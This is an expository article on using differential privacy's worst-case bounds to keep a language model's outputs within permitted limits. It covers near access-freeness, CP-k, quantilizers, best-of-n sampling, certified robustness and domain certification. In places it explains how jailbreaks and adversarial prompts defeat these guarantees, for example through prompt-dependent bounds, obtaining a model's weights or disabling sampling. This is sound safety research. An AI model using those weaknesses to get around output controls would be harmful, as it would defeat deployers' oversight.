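# Using differential privacy's worst-case guarantees to keep a language model's outputs within permitted bounds

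## What differential privacy guarantees and how it could apply to a model's behaviour

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of how well a statistical analysis protects the people whose records it uses. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it, according to NIST, the US standards institute. The definition is an inequality that limits how much the probability of any result can change when one person's record is added to or removed from the data. The same inequality can be applied to any two probability distributions, so some researchers have used it with language models, hoping to prove a limit on how often a model produces outputs that its deployer wants to rule out.

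### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token reply whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. For each prompt x, the model therefore assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible reply y, and these probabilities sum to 1.

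Suppose the deployer divides all possible replies into a permitted set and a forbidden set, F, which might include working instructions for a nerve agent. The probability that the model gives a forbidden reply to a prompt x is p(F|x), the sum of p(y|x) over every reply y in F. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are too many replies and F has no simple description. An inequality that holds for every set of outputs, including sets nobody has written down, would avoid this problem.

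### The privacy guarantee

Exact statistics can reveal private information about individuals. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, give the example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires Rick, and then updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can work out from the two averages that Rick earns $630,000, although neither reveals his salary by itself. If the company adds random noise to each average before publishing it, a reader can no longer tell whether the change comes from Rick or from the noise.

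Differential privacy sets a standard for how much noise is enough. Call any randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and returns an output a mechanism, M. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's record (some authors have in mind adding or removing a record, others replacing one). The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

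Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities refer only to M's random choices, with the data held fixed. The parameter ε limits the factor by which one record can raise the chance of any result. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1. The parameter δ lets the probability exceed that limit by up to δ. Brown and Choudhary (2026), in *Lecture 1* of a course on differential privacy, recommend thinking of ε as roughly 0.1 or 1 and δ as very small, typically 1/n² for a dataset of n records, because δ allows a rare but complete failure of privacy. The guarantee is called "pure" when δ = 0.

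An analyst reaches a chosen ε by scaling the noise to the largest effect one person can have on the result. In OpenDP's *A Framework to Understand DP*, a tutorial for a privacy software library, each person can change a sum by at most 12. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with exponentially falling sides) of scale 25 gives ε = 12/25 = 0.48.

The guarantee is worst-case because it has to hold for every person and every set of outputs, including the one millionaire in a village of farm workers and the outputs that would reveal the most. The formula has no term for the attacker, so the guarantee needs no assumption about what the attacker knows. Fioretto and colleagues point out that it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the algorithm. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point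 out that it also holds whatever outside information the attacker has. Researchers identified Netflix subscribers in a supposedly anonymous release by matching it against public film ratings. Under differential privacy, such a match would reveal no more about someone in the dataset than about someone outside it.

### Randomised response

The standard small example of differential privacy dates from 1965, before the theory existed, when Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people an embarrassing yes/no question, such as whether they have cheated on their taxes. In the version Fioretto and colleagues describe, the respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

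A person who has cheated therefore answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a person who has not cheated answers "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities are swapped for "no". The dataset here is one person's true answer, and its neighbour is the opposite answer. Each reply is at most three times as likely under one as under the other, so e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, with δ = 0.

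The analyst can still estimate how many respondents cheated. If 300 of 1,000 have cheated, the expected number of "yes" answers is 225 + 175 = 400, and an analyst who knows the coin-flipping rule can work back from 400 to 300. The analyst learns much less about any single respondent. Someone who initially believes there is a 10% chance that a respondent cheated (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%, on hearing "yes". An answer can never shift those odds by more than a factor of e^ε. The same bound applies to differentially private mechanisms in general, and *Lowering the cost of anonymization* stresses that it limits what an attacker can learn about a target even if the attacker already knows a good deal about the dataset.

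### Max divergence

To carry the definition over to language models it helps to separate the inequality from the datasets. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, do this with a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The max divergence of p from r is the largest log-ratio between the probabilities they give to the same output:

D∞(p‖r) = max over y of ln( p(y) / r(y) ).

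The max divergence D∞(p‖r) is infinite if r gives probability zero to an output that p can produce. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private exactly when D∞(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ε for all neighbouring datasets D and D′. For randomised response, the max divergence is ln 3.

Taking the maximum matters because an average can hide a large increase in the probability of a rare output. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the same log-ratio over the outputs of p. Suppose a reference produces something forbidden once in a billion replies, and a model does so once in a thousand but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Forbidden outputs have become a million times more common, but the KL divergence between the two is only about 0.013 nats (units of natural logarithm). The max divergence is 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million.

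The price of this sensitivity is that a change in a tiny corner of the distribution can send the max divergence through the roof, and Dwork and colleagues call it "rather brittle" for that reason. Their δ-approximate version discounts a little probability first:

D∞^δ(p‖r) = max over S of ln( (p(S) − δ) / r(S) ), for sets S with p(S) > δ.

Requiring this divergence to be at most ε means requiring p(S) − δ ≤ e^ε · r(S), which is the (ε, δ) inequality rearranged. Sets with p(S) ≤ δ always satisfy it. In randomised response, setting δ = 1/4 lowers the divergence from ln 3 to ln 2, because (3/4 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 2. Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026) use an equivalent form in *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*. For a given ε, the smallest δ that works is the amount by which p(y) exceeds e^ε · r(y), summed over all the outputs where it does.

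*A Tail of Two Densities* (2019), a set of mathematical notes, proves that the (ε, δ) inequality holds if the ratio stays below e^ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The converse is false, so δ is not exactly the probability that the ratio bound fails. For example, if p gives two outcomes probabilities 2/5 and 3/5 and r gives them 3/5 and 2/5, the inequality holds with e^ε = 4/3 and δ = 1/3, but the ratio exceeds 4/3 with probability 3/5.

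### The event bound

Now let p be the deployed model and r a reference model that someone has reason to consider safe. Suppose the max divergence of p from r is at most ε on a prompt x. Then:

1. For every reply y, p(y|x) ≤ e^ε · r(y|x).
2. Adding this up over all y in F gives p(F|x) ≤ e^ε · r(F|x).

This is the event bound. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove it in the same way for the event that a model's output copies a protected work. They measure divergence in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. With a failure allowance of δ, the bound becomes p(F|x) ≤ e^ε · r(F|x) + δ. This is the (ε, δ) inequality with S = F, so it needs no separate proof.

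Suppose the reference risk η = r(F|x) is 10^-9, ε = 3 and δ = 0. Since e^3 is about 20, the deployed model produces a forbidden reply with probability at most about 2 × 10^-8, or once in fifty million replies. This bound applies to any prompt for which these values hold, however adversarial the prompt is.

The factor e^ε multiplies a small number, and the product stays fairly small until ε approaches ln(1/η), which is 20.7 in this case. The bound then reaches 1 and rules nothing out. δ, however, is added directly to the bound. With δ = 10^-6, a respectable value for a privacy guarantee on a thousand records, the bound in the example rises from 2 × 10^-8 to about 10^-6. Almost all of that is δ, so making the reference safer would barely lower the bound.

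### What changes between privacy and containment

The table sets out what has to be replaced when the inequality moves from protecting records to containing a model.

| | Privacy | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions compared | One mechanism's outputs on two neighbouring datasets | The deployed model's outputs and those of a reference, or one model's outputs on two similar prompts |
| What the guarantee protects | One person's record | The limits of the permitted region |
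| Source of randomness | Noise that the data holder adds | The sampling of tokens |
| Direction of the bound | Both | Upper limit on the deployed model only |
| Role of ε | Caps the influence of one record | Caps how much likelier any output is than under the reference |
| Role of δ | Small chance of a serious leak | Extra probability of a forbidden output |
| Further requirement | None | A small reference risk η |

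In differential privacy, a data holder deliberately adds noise and chooses how much. A language model's outputs are already random when sampled, and Vyas and colleagues need no further noise for their guarantee. But the operator can turn sampling off, so that the model always picks the most likely token and gives one reply probability 1. If the reference gives that reply probability 10^-30, as it easily might for a long text, the max divergence is 69 nats. A bound on the sampled model therefore does not apply when sampling is off.

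The choice of distributions matters most, and there are three plausible pairs. The first pair is the model and the reference on the same prompt, which Vyas and colleagues use in near access-freeness. The reference then sees whatever the user typed, including any attack. They discuss the prompt "print the following text", followed by the copyrighted text. Even a reference that never trained on the text will repeat it, so η is close to 1 and the event bound holds without limiting anything. They consider this reasonable for copyright, since a word processor does not infringe when someone pastes a novel into it. That reasoning does not extend to dangerous instructions if the user can coax them out of the reference too.

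Another option is to compare the model on any prompt with a reference distribution that does not depend on the prompt, an idea behind domain certification. No attack can then raise η. But a small ε is much harder to achieve, because a useful answer to an unusual question may be extremely improbable under the reference.

The closest analogue of the original definition compares one model's outputs on two similar prompts. The prompt corresponds to the dataset, and changing a word corresponds to changing a record. This needs no separate reference, but it gives a guarantee only near prompts for which the model's outputs are already known to be within bounds, and the guarantee weakens with distance. If ε = 0.5 for each changed word and δ = 0, changing 20 words can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^10, about 22,000. A prompt that an attacker writes from scratch differs in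 more words than that, so the guarantee is weaker still.

All of these comparisons are about a single reply. How the bounds accumulate over many replies is the business of composition theorems.

### One direction is enough

Neighbouring datasets are interchangeable, so differential privacy limits the ratio of a result's probabilities in both directions. Adding one person's data can make the result neither much more likely nor much less likely. Containment only requires a limit on how much more likely an output becomes under the deployed model than under the reference, because it is not a problem if the deployed model produces nerve agent recipes far less often.

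Vyas and colleagues show how much requiring a lower bound as well as an upper bound can raise ε. Suppose two image models have each been trained on one protected image that the other was not trained on. Each outputs its own image with probability 0.001 and the other's with probability 0.000001, and they agree on everything else. A combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, then rescales them to total 1. It outputs either image only about 0.1% more often than the model that was not trained on it, so the upper bound holds with ε of about 0.001. A two-sided rule would also require the combined model's probability for each image to stay close to that of the model trained on it. Whatever probability the combined model gives an image, it will differ from one of the two models' probabilities by a factor of at least about 32, so ε would have to be about 3.5.

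With δ = 0, the upper limit also prevents the deployed model from producing any output that the reference cannot produce, even if that output is harmless or useful.

### Influence and prohibition

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the output, but it does not forbid any particular output. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer reads the study and raises the premium. The smoker is worse off, but by the definition there has been no breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record. Even a mechanism that ignores its data and prints the same nerve agent recipe every time is perfectly private, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

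A language model identical to its reference has a max divergence of zero, but if the reference gives forbidden replies half the time, so does the model. Training the model with differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits how much any one training record can influence the model, and a dangerous fact may appear in thousands of records. In the event bound, the prohibition comes entirely from η, the limit on how often the reference produces a forbidden output. Differential privacy provides no way to establish that the reference does so no more than once in a billion replies, so this has to be shown by other means.

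## The case for staying close to a trusted reference model

Developers who want to block certain outputs usually start by describing them, in written rules or in labelled examples for a classifier. This misses any harm that nobody thought to describe. Staying close to a reference model avoids the problem, because the event bound covers every set of replies, including those that nobody has yet recognised as harmful. Suppose chemists discover next year that an innocent-looking synthesis route yields a poison. A filter written today would let the route through, but a model with a ratio bound of ε = 3 will recommend it at most about 20 times as often as the reference model does.

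The deployer still needs a reason to trust the reference. But the reference can be older, weaker or trained on less data than the model people want to use, and engineers can study it for as long as they like beforehand. Researchers working on copyright and on the safety of artificial agents arrived at this idea separately.

### Near access-freeness

In US law, someone who sues for copyright infringement has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's copyright. Vyas and colleagues turned the access condition into a requirement that a generative model behave almost as if it had never had access to the work.

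They assume a function, safe, which assigns to each copyrighted work C a model safe_C that had no access to C in training. A model p is k_x-near access-free on a prompt x if

D∞(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k_x for every work C.

The model p is k-near access-free if k_x ≤ k for every prompt x. (The definition also allows other divergences, such as KL, which give weaker protection.) By the event bound, p copies C at most e^(k_x) times as often as safe_C does. Because safe_C has never encountered C, it can normally reproduce C only by coincidence, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the length of the work.

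Vyas and colleagues build safe_C with two models instead of retraining a separate model without each work. They split the training data into two disjoint shards and train one model on each, q1 and q2. If every work appears in only one training example, at least one of the two models was trained without it, and that model serves as safe_C for that work. If a work appears in up to m examples, m + 1 shards are enough, because at least one shard will not contain it.

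Sharding works better for copyright than for containment. A novel is a single item, and engineers can look for duplicates of it. But knowledge of how to make a nerve agent is scattered over textbooks and journals, and if it appears in 1,000 documents, the method requires 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data. Vyas and colleagues also mention training a model on a small "golden dataset" that people have checked carefully, which is a more natural choice for containment. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) similarly uses one safe model trained only on permissively licensed text.

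### CP-Δ and CP-k

The deployed model has to stay close to both shard models, since either could be the safe one for a given work. The CP-Δ algorithm (CP stands for copy protection, Δ for the chosen divergence) achieves this for max divergence as follows:

1. Split the data into two shards and train q1 and q2.
2. For each reply y, take the smaller of q1(y|x) and q2(y|x).
3. Add up these minima over all replies and call the total Z(x).
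4. Divide each minimum by Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to 1 again.

The minimum never exceeds either model's probability, so p(y|x) ≤ q1(y|x)/Z(x), and likewise for q2. The ratio bound is therefore ln(1/Z(x)), which depends on how much the two models overlap. Total variation distance, TV, measures their disagreement: it is half the sum of |q1(y|x) − q2(y|x)| over all replies. Each of these differences equals q1(y|x) + q2(y|x) minus twice the minimum. Summing over y gives 2·TV = 2 − 2·Z(x), so Z(x) = 1 − TV and

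k_x ≤ −ln(1 − TV(q1(·|x), q2(·|x))).

A distance of 0.5 gives a factor of 2, and a distance of 0.99 gives a factor of 100.

Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with two shard models that each recite a different memorised work half the time and otherwise sample from a common distribution. Neither model produces the other's work, so the minimum of their probabilities is zero for both works and half the common distribution everywhere else. Dividing by Z(x) = 1/2 restores the common distribution. The combined model never recites either work, and its other replies are exactly twice as likely as under either shard model, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

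The bound becomes useless when the models barely overlap, meaning the total variation (TV) distance between them is close to 1. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) points out that TV can approach 1 even when two models differ substantially on only a few tokens.

CP-Δ also has a practical drawback: nobody can add up the minima over every possible reply. CP-k needs only samples and the probabilities of those samples. It can start from any model p, including a strong one trained on all the data:

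1. Draw a reply y from p(·|x).
2. For each safe model q, compute ln(p(y|x)/q(y|x)).
3. If none of these log-ratios exceeds a threshold k, return y. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

In each round, the probability of drawing y and accepting it is at most e^k · q(y|x). If a round accepts its draw with probability ν, the probability of y in the final output is at most e^k · q(y|x)/ν, so the ratio bound is k + ln(1/ν). The algorithm needs 1/ν rounds on average, and its output distribution is within total variation 1 − ν of p. Setting k at the median log-ratio gives ν = 1/2, which adds 0.69 nats to the ratio bound and requires an average of two draws per reply. A smoothed variant accepts borderline replies with a probability between 0 and 1. With k = 0 and p = q1, it has the same output distribution as CP-Δ.

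CP-k is easy to adapt to containment. A capable model writes a reply, and a trusted model computes how likely it would have been to write the same reply. The software discards the reply if the capable model's probability is too high relative to the trusted model's, without anyone having to specify what is wrong with it.

### The image and language experiments

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They added many copies of two other pictures, totaling about 2% of the training set, and the model reproduced both. They then put the two pictures in different shards, trained a safe model on each shard, and ran CP-k with a threshold of 500 bits, or 347 nats. None of 2,000 sampled images was a copy, and the filter rejected only 3.5% of the original model's output. The log-ratios fell into two clusters, and the higher one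 consisted entirely of copies.

The paper argues that a factor of e^347 (about 2^501), though enormous, may still be a meaningful guarantee, because a safe model would produce any particular CIFAR-10 image with a probability of roughly 2^-7680. Multiplying by that factor leaves less than 2^-7000. This bounds only exact copies, however. For a whole category of forbidden outputs, which the reference might produce once in a billion times, a factor of this size rules out nothing. The filter worked because the copies were so clearly separated from everything else.

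The language experiment used two pairs of models, one with 350 million parameters per model and the other with 125 million. The models in each pair were trained on disjoint parts of C4, a large body of web text, and CP-Δ then combined their distributions separately for each token. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. Cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, fell from 3.2 to 3.16 for the larger models and from 3.87 to 3.78 for the smaller ones. The bound k_x averaged 0.228 per token for the larger pair, which is 7% of the entropy of the token distribution (3.225), and 0.508, or 13%, for the smaller pair.

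The log-ratio between the combined model and the safe model can add up over a long passage, but a verbatim copy also becomes less likely as its length grows. By the paper's admittedly crude extrapolation, a 100-token passage with a log-probability of about −320 under the safe model would have at most about −300 under the combined model, still a negligible probability. The extrapolation depends on the forbidden output being one long string. Advice on making a poison does not become rarer as replies get longer. If the safe model gives such advice once in a billion replies, and the log-ratio grows at the same average rate, the bound on the probability of such advice under the combined model would reach 1 within about 150 tokens.

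### How it differs from differential privacy

Vyas and colleagues describe several ways near access-freeness differs from differential privacy besides the one-sided bound. Privacy protects information in any form, so revealing a patient's diagnosis is a violation however the model words it, whereas copyright protects only a particular expression. Leaking a few bits can seriously damage privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright. Differential privacy also constrains the training procedure and hence the trained model, while near access-freeness constrains only the outputs, so a network whose weights contained the entire training set could still satisfy it.

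The algorithms also differ in that private training adds noise, which often lowers quality considerably, whereas CP-Δ and CP-k accept any training procedure unchanged and work on the resulting probabilities. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) calls it surprising that this works without added noise. For containment, because the guarantee covers only outputs, it holds only while the deployer controls the sampling. Anyone who obtains the strong model's weights can run it without the test.

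### A bound for each prompt

The bound k_x depends on the prompt. The language experiment averaged it over random passages of training text, but even if the average is low, k_x could be enormous on a prompt an attacker chooses. Cohen shows how severe this problem can be for CP-Δ, using a training procedure that stores a lookup table from a short description of each work to its full text.

Suppose a user enters the description of a work C that is in the first shard. The model q1 has an entry for C and returns it with probability 1. The model q2 has no such entry, so it samples normally and gives C a probability of, say, 10^-50. The minimum of the two is 10^-50 for C and zero for every other reply. Dividing by Z(x) = 10^-50 gives C a probability of 1 in the combined model. This does not contradict the theorem, because k_x on this prompt is 115 nats and the bound on the probability of copying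 is 1. Cohen notes that under CP-k the same construction can produce a model that sometimes never finishes, since the test may reject every reply the model proposes.

The lookup table is artificial, but the two shard models can disagree this strongly wherever one of them has memorised something. CP-Δ is therefore not k-near access-free for any k fixed in advance. An operator can restore a fixed bound by allowing CP-k only T draws and returning nothing if they all fail. Each draw contributes at most e^k · q(y|x) to the probability of y, so the bound is k + ln T on every prompt, but users may get no reply on prompts where the models disagree. Even a small fixed k covers only one reply at a time, and Cohen also proves that it does not prevent a user from reconstructing the training data over many queries.

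### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had reached the same inequality some years earlier, in a 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers, while working on a different problem. An agent that maximises a utility function will exploit anything its designers left out of that function. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

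Taylor's alternative starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the actions of people doing the same job. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by utility and samples from the top fraction q of D. An action a inside that fraction has probability D(a)/q, an action below it has probability zero, and an action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under D, which is a ratio bound of ln(1/q).

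Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that an action does, which the utility function omits and nobody needs to know. Writing Q for the quantilizer's distribution,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The event bound is the special case where c is 1 for forbidden actions and 0 for all others.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy can achieve more utility under the same guarantee. Suppose an agent must keep its expected harm within 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible harm function c. For any action a, one possible c is 1 for a and 0 for everything else, so the agent's probability of choosing a cannot exceed D(a)/q. Within these caps, the agent gets the most utility by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best,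 and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose q = 0.1 and D is the behaviour of human traders, and that one in 10,000 of their actions sets off a crash that costs other people $1 billion. The expected harm is then $100,000 per action. The quantilizer samples from the tenth of actions with the highest predicted profit. In the worst case, that tenth contains all the crash-inducing actions, so the quantilizer causes a crash once in 1,000 actions and the expected harm rises to $1 million per action. A maximiser would cause a crash every time if that were the most profitable outcome. The designers could lower q to make more money, but at q = 1/10,000 the bound on the probability of a crash reaches 1, so every action the quantilizer takes could cause one.

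*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the omitted effects can be good as well as bad. For example, human traders may sometimes calm a panic, and a quantilizer that selects for profit might never do so. A one-sided ratio bound does not limit such losses. Carey proves that if the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee.

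Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games, each with a reward that did not match the real aim. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning agents earned high rewards on all three but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at Mountain Car (driving a car out of a valley) and video pinball. The trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

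### Best-of-n sampling

A language model has too many possible replies to rank them all, so developers use best-of-n sampling, which takes less computation. The software draws n replies from a reference model, scores them with a reward function and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as simple and popular.

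Best-of-n can return only a reply that the reference has drawn. The probability that a particular reply y is among n draws is at most n · r(y|x), so best-of-n has a ratio bound of ln n, which is 2.3 nats for n = 10 and 6.9 for n = 1,000. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, gives this proof and notes that it holds for any way of choosing among the draws, even a malicious one. Any such rule is near access-free at ln n nats relative to the reference, for the whole reply, whatever its length.

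Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution when no two replies have the same score. If a is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and b the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns y with probability a^n − b^n. For a rare reply that scores higher than all others, this is 1 − (1 − r(y|x))^n, or almost exactly n · r(y|x). The full factor of n therefore occurs when the highest-scoring reply is one that the reference almost never produces. For common replies the factor is smaller. If the reference has only two possible replies, equally likely, best-of-n can at most double the probability of either, however large n is.

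Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can each make an output at most 10 times as likely as it is under the reference model. A 0.1-quantilizer always draws from the top tenth of the distribution, while the best of ten draws comes from there only about 65% of the time.

The table compares the maximum factor by which each method can raise the probability of a reply.

| Method | Maximum factor | Same on every prompt? | Source of the replies |
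|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Δ | 1/(1 − TV) | No | A combination of two shard models |
| CP-k | e^k/ν | No | Any model, subject to a test |
| q-quantilizer | 1/q | Yes | The reference |
| Best-of-n | n | Yes | The reference |

The methods with a fixed factor only choose among replies the reference could have produced. Their bound applies to every set of replies, including the set of correct answers, so it also limits how often they can solve a problem. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-64 solves it at most 64 times in a million. Vijayavallabh wanted a reference free of protected works and found that the largest openly licensed model to pass the vetting was Comma-7B, which is far weaker than the leading models. CP-k can use a stronger model, but the same limit applies, so k has to be higher the more that model's answers differ from the reference's.

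### A guarantee relative to the reference

All of these factors multiply the reference risk η, so someone has to show that η is small. One way is to sample from the reference. If N draws contain no forbidden reply, η is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, and best-of-n produces a forbidden reply with probability at most 3n/N. Vijayavallabh calculates that certifying a risk below 1% for n = 64 takes 19,200 clean draws. Certifying that η is at most 10^-9 would take three billion. Someone also has to recognise forbidden replies among the samples, which requires some of the work of defining harm that the reference was supposed to avoid.

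Such a test also covers only the prompts it samples, but users write their own. If a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in the work, for instance, the reference model itself copies it. Besides their comparison with a word processor, Vyas and colleagues reply that one strength of the framework is that it lets people discuss such cases quantitatively. Cohen agrees that the user is at fault here, but argues that a guarantee should protect blameless users from copying by accident. The legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose criticism Cohen reports, answer that a copyist cannot defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

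For dangerous instructions, it doesn't matter who is to blame. Suppose the reference model gives a recipe for a nerve agent once in a billion replies to ordinary questions, but three times in ten after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat its safety training. The event bound for best-of-10 on the jailbreak prompt is then 10 × 0.3 = 3, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

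A deployer could still argue that a relative guarantee is enough if the reference is already public. Anyone who can jailbreak the reference can get the recipe from it, and on prompts where the reference is reliable, the new model is at most e^ε times as likely to produce a forbidden output. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a slightly better version of a model that anyone can download, but it does not help a deployer whose reference is private, or one who needs the recipe to be unobtainable with any prompt.

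## The case for a reference that never sees the prompt

Near access-freeness and best-of-n sampling give the reference model the same prompt as the deployed model, so a jailbreak that raises r(F|x) also raises the limit on p(F|x). One remedy is to compare the deployed model with a fixed distribution over replies, r(y), that takes no prompt at all. The event bound then becomes

p(F|x) ≤ e^ε · r(F) + δ for every prompt x,

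and nothing an attacker types can change the right-hand side. The reference risk η = r(F) is now a single number, so engineers can estimate it once by sampling from the reference, instead of testing every kind of prompt.

The reference has to give a good answer a reasonable probability without knowing the question, which is difficult. The first researchers to use differential privacy against hostile inputs did not have this problem, because they compared one model's outputs on two similar inputs.

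### Similar inputs as neighbouring datasets

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, such as a stop sign with a sticker that a self-driving car reads as a yield sign. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence called PixelDP, which treats the image as the database and each pixel as a record. It adds random noise early in the network, scaled to the most that an input change of a chosen size can alter the values at that point. Later layers cannot weaken the guarantee, because any computation on a differentially private output is also differentially private. The classifier runs many times with fresh noise and averages the scores for each label.

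Let s_k(x) be the average score of the winning label k, and s_i(x) that of its closest rival. If the noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for changes up to the chosen size, then for any altered image x′ within that size:

1. The winner's score is at least (s_k(x) − δ)/e^ε.
2. No rival's score is more than e^ε · s_i(x) + δ.
3. The label therefore cannot change if s_k(x) > e^(2ε) · s_i(x) + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

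With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, a score of 0.7 against 0.2 passes because 0.7 exceeds e × 0.2, which is about 0.54. An attack twice as large doubles ε and raises the threshold to e² × 0.2, or about 1.48, so the certificate no longer holds.

PixelDP guaranteed the correct label for about 60% of test images on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, against changes of up to 0.1 in Euclidean length. Ordinary accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size can shift one value by 0.1, or every value in an ImageNet picture by about 0.0002.

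*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to text, treating the sentence as the database and each word as a record. Its certificate covers text classifiers and holds only against attackers who swap a limited number of words for listed synonyms.

Defences for language models have mostly kept the idea of similar inputs but not used differential privacy. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the results. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that an attack string always fails once k of its characters have changed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models weakened gradually. The curve they fitted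 to one attack on Llama 2 levels off at a success rate of 1.3%. They therefore assume only that the attack rarely succeeds after k changes, and estimate how rarely from data on known attacks.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens of the user's message and take a majority vote on whether to refuse. If a message has 50 tokens and each vote uses 10, the probability that a vote uses none of the edited tokens is 0.504 for three edits and 0.397 for four. A unanimous decision therefore survives any three edits, because more than half the votes stay the same, but four edits could overturn it. The paper's inequality is too lenient and would certify the decision against four edits as well. In tests on Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

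These certificates concern a label or a decision to refuse, but containment needs a limit on the probabilities of replies. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, come closer by measuring how far a bounded change to the input can shift the next-token distribution. However, they use KL divergence rather than max divergence, and they tested the measure only on two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M.

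All of this work covers only changes of limited size to a given input, so it offers no guarantee against a jailbreak written from scratch.

### Domain certification

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) aim to cover every prompt in deployments with a narrow purpose. For example, a health service's chatbot should not explain how to commit tax fraud, whatever string of symbols the user adds to the request.

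Every possible reply belongs to a target domain, a forbidden set F or a harmless remainder. A reply belongs in F if someone would have a motive to extract it or if it could hurt anyone. "The sky is blue", repeated three times, is off topic for a medical chatbot but can stay in the remainder. A love poem is also harmless, but a deployer might put it in F because requests for free poetry would increase the computing bill.

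The guarantee has two levels. An atomic certificate is a per-string cap: a number c(y) such that p(y|x) ≤ c(y) for every prompt x. A domain certificate applies one cap, c, to the whole forbidden set:

p(y|x) ≤ c for every prompt x and every y in F.

Emde and colleagues write these caps as ε, but they are probabilities and not ratio bounds.

Such caps would be easy to obtain from an oracle, a distribution that generates the target domain and gives every forbidden string probability zero. If the deployed model's max divergence from the oracle were finite on every prompt, the model could never produce a forbidden string. Nobody has an oracle, so Emde and colleagues replace it with a guide, a small language model trained from scratch only on text from the target domain. The guide computes r(y), the probability of the reply without the prompt. That probability is above zero even for forbidden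 strings, but in their experiments it shrank roughly exponentially with the length of off-topic text.

### The VALID algorithm

VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal) adapts the rejection test that Vyas and colleagues use in CP-k. Let L be a capable model, and let N be the number of tokens in a reply y. Given a threshold k and a maximum number of draws T, the algorithm works as follows:

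1. Draw a reply y from L(·|x).
2. If log₂( L(y|x)/r(y) ) ≤ kN, return y.
3. Otherwise discard y and draw again.
4. After T failed draws, abstain.

The theorem says that the resulting system p satisfies

p(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · r(y) for every prompt x.

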